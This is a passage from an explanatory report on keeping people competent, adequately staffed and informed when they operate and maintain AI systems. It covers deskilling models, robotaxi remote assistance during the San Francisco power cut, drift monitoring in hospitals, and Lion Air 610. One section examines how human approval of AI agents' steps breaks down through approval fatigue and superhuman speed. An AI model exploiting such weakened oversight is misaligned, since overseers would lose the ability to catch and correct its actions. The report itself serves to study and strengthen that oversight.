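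d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

In Gan and Gan's example, the baseline is 0.25, which represents people without special training, and the organisation wrongly flags 5% of sound work.

Extra reviewer skill improves error detection less when the checker is already good. For reviewers with a skill of 0.48 and a checker that contributes 2.25, one more unit of skill raises the share of errors caught from 53% to 64%. With a checker that contributes 16, the same unit raises it only from 99.3% to 99.5%, so practice seems hardly worthwhile. The extra unit would help much more if that checker broke down, raising the share from 21.5% to 37%, but the organisation would get this benefit only until the checker was working again.

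Gan and Gan simulated how much practice an organisation would choose with each of three checkers, and what would happen when each checker failed after working for a long time.

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
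| 16 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model that uses assumed costs and rates of skill loss, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. Detection recovers in the last column because the organisation starts to rebuild skill as soon as the checker fails.

The simulated organisation gives up practice because doing so is cheaper, even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During breakdowns, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

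An organisation that can't tolerate such a drop has to set a minimum share of errors to catch when the checker fails, since minimising average cost won't guarantee one. In the model, a 50% minimum adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it adds about 15%. Organisations that don't bear all the harm from their errors keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

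The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a breakdown. If the reviewers who caught 21.5% of errors wrongly flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors. This would help only if someone had time to deal with the extra flags.

The model assumes that a better checker makes human skill less useful. Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, in which case an organisation might keep more practice. The model also assumes that people notice when the checker fails. If the checker keeps running but misses more errors, nobody will know to start retraining. The evidence from aviation and colonoscopy is consistent with people performing worse unaided after working with automation, but it doesn't show that organisations cut practice for the reason in the model.

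### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may plan to retrain people after a system fails, but retraining can't help with decisions that people have to make before it takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the organisation needs at the start of a breakdown if it expects no new skill in the meantime:

Starting skill = required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training counts. If people lose 10% of their skill each period (q = 0.9), training takes four periods to count (L = 4), and the task always requires a skill of 1, the organisation has to start with a skill of 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

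The exponent is three because people make the first decision before they have lost any skill. If they start with a skill level of 1.372, they have 1.235 at the second decision, 1.111 at the third and 1 at the fourth. If they start with 1, they have 0.729 by the fourth.

These amounts are on the model's scale of skill, so the organisation wouldn't necessarily need 37% more staff or practice. In the example above, reviewers who must still catch 50% of errors at the fourth decision have to catch about 60% at the first. Longer training requires a much larger reserve. If training took ten periods to take effect, the organisation would have to start with 2.58 times the required skill.

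The reserve can be smaller if trainees will qualify during the breakdown, or if doing the work by hand keeps people in practice. To use the calculation, an organisation has to know how fast its own people lose skill, which is hard to measure. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases is too small to detect the skill lost in one period in their example. An organisation would need more cases, a longer wait between tests or combined results from several people.

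### Rules that set minimum practice

Some regulators already require people to practise. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Each year, every licensed operator also takes an operating test and practises responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

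US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the relevant type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule doesn't ensure that they can keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, the sort of skill Casner and colleagues found weaker.

In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was in a poor position to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

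The reactor rules are a better model for AI systems because they combine practice with a test. An operator could complete the required shifts without encountering a fault, and so get no practice at dealing with one. The annual test and the simulated events partly make up for this. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check an AI system's work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum.

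In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. Separate records would be useful immediately because they would show whether a hospital has a problem. Switching the AI off is less certain to prevent one. The endoscopists in the Polish study did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If the cause was habit, they may have needed feedback on how they were searching as well as time without the AI.

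Practising without AI may also put patients at risk. If AI helps an endoscopist find more adenomas, she is more likely to miss one when she works without it. Simulators and recorded videos avoid this risk, but they may not include the range of cases she would see in real work.

### Which skills can be allowed to go

In a letter, Van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every loss of skill as damage. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilot.

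The objection is sound, since practice takes time that people could spend on patients or passengers. But van de Sande and colleagues also say that reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Gan and Gan add that people may need little or no reserve of skill if the organisation can safely delay the work, stop the service, use a second checker or bring in experts in time. Together these conditions mean that an organisation can let a skill lapse if nobody would need it when the system stops or makes a mistake, or if some other protection would take effect before anyone was harmed.

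People can safely lose the skill of long division, because someone whose calculator breaks can find another. But a flight crew still needs to be able to keep track of the aircraft's position, because if their displays fail, they can't stop in mid-air while someone else works out where they are.

Endoscopists need to keep their skill at finding polyps until a hospital can show that the AI, or some other check, finds the polyps that matter without their help. The AI can miss a polyp while it appears to be working normally. Nobody then knows to postpone the procedure, so the endoscopist's own search is the patient's only protection during it. A breakdown alone is a weak reason to preserve the skill, because a hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until the AI is working again.

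To apply the test, an organisation has to know how its system can fail, and it may not know this when the system is new. If it keeps a skill that turns out to be unnecessary, it has wasted some practice time and can stop, but a skill that it gives up and still needs may take years to restore, particularly if the people who could have taught it have retired.

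## Workload, staffing and authority

An operator who has kept her skill still needs time to use it, and organisations often buy automation so they can employ fewer operators. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how much work each machine creates. What she can do about a problem also depends on her authority.

### Too much work and too little

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to her capacity. An overloaded operator hurries, skips checks and accepts the system's answer because she has no time to question it. An underloaded operator's attention drifts, and she loses track of what the system is doing. Automation can cause both problems in the same job because it removes routine work and leaves the emergencies. Staff hired to cover an average day may have too little to do on most days and far too much on the worst day.

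The most widely used measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers published in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and those choices set each scale's weight in the score. Many researchers now just average the six ratings, so ratings of 80, 10, 90, 70, 50 and 30 give a score of 55.

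A low workload score may mean that the person had nothing to do, so it doesn't prove that the job is well designed. Uneventful jobs don't always get low scores, either, and Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in a 2008 review that people find long watches for rare events mentally hard and stressful.

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity during the work. For example, she might press a button whenever a light comes on. If she takes 0.4 seconds with nothing else to do and 0.9 seconds while supervising ten vehicles, supervising them is taking up some of her attention. Researchers have to score the main task too, because she may neglect the vehicles to watch for the light. A slow response can also mean she is bored, so it helps to combine this measure with a questionnaire.

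### How many machines can one person run?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run the fan-out. A simple estimate uses the neglect time, which is how long a machine can be left alone, and the interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a driverless car runs for 28 minutes, then needs 2 minutes of help. The fan-out, or the number of cars one operator can handle, is 28 ÷ 2 + 1 = 15, because the operator can help 14 other cars while the first one runs. But 15 cars would keep the operator busy every minute, and no two cars could need help at once. Real calls bunch together, so some cars have to wait.

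A simple queue shows how long. Each vehicle calls for help twice an hour on average, at random times, and calls vary in length around an average of 2 minutes. If u is the share of the operator's time that calls take up:

Average wait = average call length × u ÷ (1 − u)

This formula overstates the wait because a stopped vehicle makes no new calls. The last column of the table corrects for this, on the assumption that each vehicle calls after an average of 30 minutes of driving.

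| Vehicles per operator | Operator's time taken up (simple queue) | Average wait (simple queue) | Average wait if stopped vehicles make no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit | 4.6 minutes |

The correction makes a large difference with 14 vehicles, partly because more of them are stopped. On average, 2.3 of the 14 are stopped at any moment, compared with 1.2 when the operator has ten.

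Operators can also share vehicles. In the simple queue, the average wait is 28 minutes when ten operators each look after their own 14 vehicles, and 2.3 minutes when they share all 140. Whoever is free takes the next call, so no vehicle waits for a busy operator while another operator is idle.

Both versions of the queue assume that one vehicle's call doesn't make another's more likely. If all 140 vehicles called at once and every call took exactly 2 minutes, the average wait would be 13 minutes and the last vehicles would wait 26 minutes. Sharing wouldn't help, because no operator would be idle.

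### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It confirmed that the power cut had also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests to remote assistants, and that the resulting backlog had delayed responses and added to congestion.

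Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January filing to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon without causing the cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and responses slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest.

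Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and Waymo says it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed help. The power cut shows that requests for help can arrive together, but the filing doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so nobody outside the company can compare the waits with those in the queue model.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. This would be hard for remote assistants who handle each car as a separate request.

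The Voice of San Francisco reports that city officials called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one person was on hold for 53 minutes. California's AB 1777 requires companies to let emergency officials speak to a remote staff member within 30 seconds, according to a comment by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters going to two fires, one at the substation.

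Waymo called the event a novel challenge and said its approach had worked in smaller power cuts. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed. "This is not an edge case," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). "California loses power all the time." Her criticism is persuasive, because a company can foresee that many cars will face the same problem at once in a power cut, even if it has never experienced such a large one.

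Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and can mark an area as having no power. Waymo told a city hearing that cars in a marked area no longer need remote confirmation at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Reducing requests is sensible, since a company can't easily find hundreds of trained staff within minutes. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so it needs evidence that its cars cross junctions with dark lights safely without them. The change also won't help much in an earthquake or a flood, when cars may need help with different problems.

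### What companies say about staffing

Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator how many stops there had been, claiming the number was confidential. At the city hearing in March 2026, its representatives also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, about remote assistance. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Without that figure, the number of vehicles per agent is not enough to judge workload. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. An operator in the queue example couldn't cope with 43 vehicles. But if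 each call took only 20 seconds, two calls an hour from each vehicle would take up less than half of her time.

Waymo told Markey that an agent's advice reaches the car in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The average could be that short even if waits were very long on one evening in December.

Markey's report focuses more on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Waymo's median latency is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Latency matters greatly when someone is steering remotely, but the cars in San Francisco were stopped, waiting for an agent. Even the shortest stop counted in Waymo's filing lasted two minutes, 480 times the median latency for the Philippines.

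The companies were more forthcoming about working hours. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, has the longest shifts of the four that gave details.

| Company | Hours and breaks of remote staff |
|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week; staff must leave their desks during breaks |
| May Mobility | About 7 hours of active work; 10 minutes' break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
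| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks, plus lunch; at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Typically 9-hour shifts; agents can log out when tired, and the system passes their tasks to others |

These rules deal with fatigue, but shorter shifts don't prevent a surge of calls. A Zoox policy might. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the most useful of these measures in a citywide emergency, when a company may have no spare staff.

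Legislators have considered setting a fixed staffing ratio instead. An analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, a bill on driverless vehicles, lists a required ratio of remote staff to vehicles among the bill's provisions. An inspector can easily check a ratio, but one that provides ample staff for cars that seldom need help could be dangerous for cars that need it often. A company could give better evidence that its staffing is adequate by simulating a surge in requests for help and measuring how long the vehicles wait.

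### Supervising many AI agents

Office workers increasingly face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks such as changing software or making payments. One person may have several running at once, each stopping now and then for approval.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that requiring a user to approve an AI agent's steps wears down the abilities this oversight depends on. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe. To judge properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, stated reasoning, tool use and results, which appear faster than she can read them. After many requests, she may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what she approves. When several agents work together, she also has to notice failures between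 them, such as one agent not passing on information that another needs.

Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, is a misleading measure of this work. If an agent runs for ten minutes between approvals and each approval takes one minute, fan-out is 11. If the person stops reading and approves each request in ten seconds, fan-out rises to 61. An employer who looked only at output might mistake the increase for a gain in productivity.

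Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for this pattern of falling review times and unchanged approval rates. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI, and shifts that divide long-running or high-stakes work among several people. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change how they work just to score well. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test whether these remedies improve the supervision of agents.

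Asking people for fewer approvals may help more than making the approvals easier to endure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that humans can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with batch review as another option. For example, an agent might edit a draft freely but need approval before sending it to a customer.

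The Singapore Consensus would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This saves work, but the person approving actions then gets less practice and sees fewer errors, so she may be worse at judging the requests that still reach her. Some systems may also act too fast for human approval. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight is difficult where many agents interact at superhuman speed, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for irreversible actions.

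### Authority to intervene

Authority to intervene is the recognised right to stop, change or override what a system is doing, and the means to do so before harm occurs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what this requires for AI agents: a limit on what the agent may do alone, a checkpoint where the risk justifies one, an independent basis for judgement, and a decision that can stop the action.

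People often have the authority to intervene but lack the information or time to use it well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but had little independent information to suggest they should. Uber's operator in Tempe could brake at any time, but the system alerted her too late.

Most robotaxi companies say that their remote assistants only advise the car, which can reject the advice, but Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Even advice alone can cause a violation. According to an NTSB investigation cited in Markey's report, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The car's ability to reject advice didn't prevent this, so the assistant's judgement still mattered to the children's safety.

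### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

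The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber's design relied on her to react in an emergency, but she still had some control because she could have watched the road. Elish's idea explains why it was a mistake to blame only her, but it doesn't show that she deserved no blame.

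There is also a case for holding the nearest person responsible. People take more care when they know a task is theirs, and an operator has less reason to watch the system if it is always blamed for accidents. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) gives accountability as the reason for keeping a human involved, since someone must be responsible if AI makes a wrong decision. However, the experimental evidence that accountability makes people more careful is weak, since Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they tested this with pilots.

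Even if responsibility motivates people to be careful, they can only be as careful as their time and authority allow. Waymo measures its remote agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies those who make mistakes until they have retrained. These rules give agents good reason to be careful, but also reason to hurry when calls are backing up, and retraining an agent afterwards does not reduce the backlog. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

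The two arguments are compatible if people are responsible for what they have authority over. A remote agent can reasonably answer for how carefully she handles a call, while the managers who decide how many cars to run, how many agents to employ and when to suspend the service should answer for how long the cars wait.

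## Maintaining and supporting a system that changes

An operator with enough time, skill and authority may still make mistakes because the AI system has changed since she learned to use it. A maintainer is supposed to notice such changes, correct the harmful ones and warn her about the rest. The maintainer depends on support staff, who often hear about problems first.

### The maintenance cycle

The maintainer's work is a cycle, and each step has its own human factors problem. The table uses the mammography aid as an example.

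| Step | What the maintainer does | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Tracks how many images the aid flags and, where possible, how many cancers it catches | Performance can fall while the status light stays green |
| Notice a fault | Decides that a change is more than chance | No single wrong output proves that anything has changed |
| Diagnose | Works out whether the cause is the model, the images or the way people use the aid | The cause may be a scanner that another department runs |
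| Repair or update | Corrects the scanner, changes the threshold or installs a new model | Often only the developer can alter the model |
| Revalidate | Tests the aid on local cases with known answers | Such cases are scarce, and the clinic wants the aid back |
| Return to service | Approves the restart and keeps the old version in reserve | The person who approves it may not have seen the tests |
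| Tell the users | Explains what has changed and which habits to drop | The developer may not know which new mistakes the aid makes |

Unlike a broken pump, which leaks or stops, a learned model that receives unfamiliar images keeps producing scores in the usual format, so nothing prompts the maintainer to investigate. If she does investigate, she may find nothing wrong with the model itself. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, new imaging protocols and changing patient populations among the causes of falling performance. In laboratories, the cause may be a new batch of reagent, a different analyser or a change in how test results reach the model, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*. For example, if a laboratory starts to report a substance in different units and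 nobody adjusts the connection to the model, every value it receives for that substance will be wrong by the same factor.

A hospital engineer usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. She can compare the model's inputs with its outputs, and if she finds a problem, she has to persuade the developer that it exists.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments choose warning and stopping thresholds in advance. If performance falls past a threshold, the department investigates or, if patients might be at risk, temporarily suspends the aid. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand also spares the maintainer an argument with a busy clinic about whether a fall is bad enough to switch the aid off. The article advises finding the cause before retraining the model. Otherwise, a developer might retrain it on images from a badly adjusted scanner, and its performance could fall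 again once someone fixed the scanner. Each update should also have a named approver and a plan for returning to the previous version.

Few organisations have defined what a maintainer of AI needs to know. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) makes leaders responsible for keeping their staff competent, but acknowledges that the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles. The ministry expects people in existing roles to do most of the work, and their competencies may need reassessing.

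### Why drift is hard to see

Suppose an aid's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The number of confirmed cancers the maintainer needs to detect the fall is:

Confirmed cases = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the result is (0.494 + 0.337)² ÷ 0.01, or about 69 cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital has to examine about 3,450 people to find that many cases.

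| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed if 2% have the condition | Patients needed if 0.6% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 11,500 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 42,200 |

The last column is closer to breast screening. A programme that screens 10,000 women a year would need nearly 14 months to detect the fall to 80%. By then the aid would have missed about 14 of the 69 cancers instead of seven.

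Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the maintainer knows about the cancers the aid missed. If the hospital investigates only the women the aid flags, every cancer it confirms is one the aid caught, and sensitivity appears to be 100%. Radiologists who read every image will find some of the missed cancers. The rest may go undetected until the women develop symptoms, months or years later.

If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital that checks 20 stable tools can expect one false alarm per round, which takes time to investigate. A stricter test would not solve the problem, because it would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

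Maintainers can look for earlier signs of change in the images and outputs without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. For example, researchers who studied Google's mammography system recalibrated it because live data differed from past data.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts. They ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools to simulate everyday use, and monitored three things:

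- Images: the platform flagged X-rays that looked unlike the rest. There were few, and most had image quality problems that staff could fix.
- Outputs: a running total, adjusted for patients' age and sex, showed whether a tool had begun to report a finding more or less often. The researchers tuned it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds, such as a rise from 10% of X-rays to about 18%. Most findings stayed stable.
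- Agreement: four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other.

Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of growing automation bias. The readers might instead have learned that the tool was usually right. The study wasn't designed to measure the tools' accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the few changes in output affected patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

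The monitoring also needed upkeep. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they could report on images and outputs for only the other trust.

Rising agreement makes another warning sign less useful. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability* suggests that maintainers watch for frequent overrides, since users who keep rejecting a model's output may have noticed a fault. But users who come to trust the model too much will reject less of its output even as the model gets worse. A low override rate can mean that the system is working well or that users aren't checking its output.

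It is unclear how often deployed tools get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that tested 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields and found that 91% degraded over time. The article warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

### How many hospitals check

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey of US hospitals about predictive models built into electronic health records, such as those that predict which patients will deteriorate. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used these models. Of those, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them. Only 58% did this follow-up for all or most of their models, and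 18% of hospitals didn't know whether they did it.

The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, and about half of hospitals responded. "Evaluated" could mean anything from a careful local study to a quick look at a dashboard. The results also depend on how researchers count the answers. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated models for accuracy in 2023. A *Health Affairs* study described by Healthcare Dive found that 61% had tested accuracy on their own data. According to a University of Minnesota summary, that study used the same year's survey.

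Responsibility for these checks is often shared. In 2024, 74% of the hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The most common accountable group was a special committee (66% of hospitals), while IT staff were accountable in only 41%. Several groups can bring different knowledge to an evaluation, but each may assume that another is monitoring the model day to day. A committee that meets once a month is also badly placed to notice quickly when a model's output changes.

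### When a better model makes a worse team

After a maintainer finds a problem, the developer may offer an updated model that is more accurate on average. The update can still make the person and the AI perform worse together.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

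In a hypothetical example, the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all on younger patients. The doctor checks the predictions for those patients and catches 40 of the errors, so ten affect patients. The new version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, but all are on elderly patients, whose predictions she doesn't check. All 20 affect patients, twice as many as before, even though the system makes fewer errors overall.

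Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what worked before:

Compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. In the example, the old version was right in 950 cases and the new one is right in 930 of those, which gives a score of 0.98. This is a high score, even though the doctor now lets through twice as many errors. The score treats all new errors alike, but the harmful ones occur where users have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also define a "locally compatible" update, which must be right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. That would rule out the doctor's update, but a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out what each of them trusts.

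They tested the idea with online workers, who played a game in which an AI assistant judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or they could get the correct answer and earn nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

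Halfway through 150 rounds, some players received an updated system that was right 85% of the time. Their results improved when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it introduced new kinds, they did worse than players would have with the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The game may exaggerate how much users lose from an update. A radiologist can seldom describe an aid's mistakes as simply as "blue squares", so she may have less useful knowledge for an update to invalidate. But the game may also understate the loss, because players saw the result of every decision immediately. A radiologist may wait months to learn that the aid missed a cancer, which would make its new pattern of mistakes much slower to learn.

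Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible models. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The second version performed better every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one got right. A commercial update would rarely change the training data so much, so these scores are probably lower than a hospital would see.

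Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. In the experiments, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, whereas a large one reduced accuracy noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) considers how to adjust this trade-off for individual users. That could suit people who rely on a system in different ways, but a maintainer would then have to test many versions instead of one.

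A hospital can check compatibility without access to the model's internals. Before installing an update, the maintainer can run both versions on the same past cases and list those that only the old version got right. Suppose these cases include 500 confirmed cancers. The old version caught 450 and the new version catches 460, but the new version misses 15 that the old one caught. Radiologists could review those 15 images in an hour and learn more about the update than they would from its average accuracy. The Ministry of Defence's directive requires a similar test of existing behaviour after retraining an AI system. It also requires projects to involve users, including maintainers and support staff, in testing updates.

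### Lion Air flight 610

Maintenance can fail even when automation follows rules engineers wrote. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the one it used on this flight was wrong by about 21 degrees.

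The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the sensor back to Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida that had worked on it in November 2017. Xtra used a different test instrument from the one in the manufacturer's manual and had no written instructions for it. A switch in the wrong position could introduce an error that the final test would not reveal. KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration later revoked the company's repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

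The aircraft needed a replacement sensor because the original was also faulty. Warnings about speed and altitude had appeared on the captain's display several times since 26 October. An engineer in Manado traced the problem to the sensor but had no spare. He reset the circuit breakers, the tests passed, and he released the aircraft with a fault that was likely to return.

On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor from Xtra. He lacked the recommended test equipment, so he used an approved alternative, moving the sensor by hand and reading the values on a computer. He said the sensor passed. Boeing and US investigators later found that this test would have exposed such a large error. The engineer hadn't written down the values, although his company required it, and the photographs he offered as evidence came from another aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether he had done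 the test properly.

That evening, another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. A stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout the flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After more than three minutes, the crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, which adjusts the tail. They trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight.

In the maintenance log, the captain recorded only the three warnings the aircraft had displayed, for airspeed, altitude and control feel. He left out the stall warning, the nose-down movements and the switches. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the problems were connected. He believed, for example, that the stall warning resulted from the airspeed problem.

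The engineer in Jakarta therefore looked for the wrong fault. He followed the manual's procedure for an altitude disagreement, cleaned the air pressure lines and released the aircraft without doing a required leak test. Even the full procedures for the logged airspeed and altitude warnings did not include a check of the sensor's values. A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have led him to that check, but a software error had disabled the warning on aircraft without an optional display. Boeing knew about the error and had decided that the fix could wait for the next display update.

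The captain also filed a safety report that night. It arrived outside office hours, and the safety department didn't process it until the next day. A duty manager who received his account treated it as a routine technical problem because it left out the same details as the log.

The next crew faced the same faults but didn't know how the earlier crew had dealt with them. Their manuals also didn't mention MCAS, the system that was pushing the nose down.

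Better upkeep might have prevented the crash, but KNKT also blames the design. A single bad sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. An aircraft's safety should not depend on every technician and engineer doing every test properly. These events also show how easily information about a fault can get lost between the people who see it and those who have to repair it, which is a risk for AI systems too.

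### AI aids for maintainers

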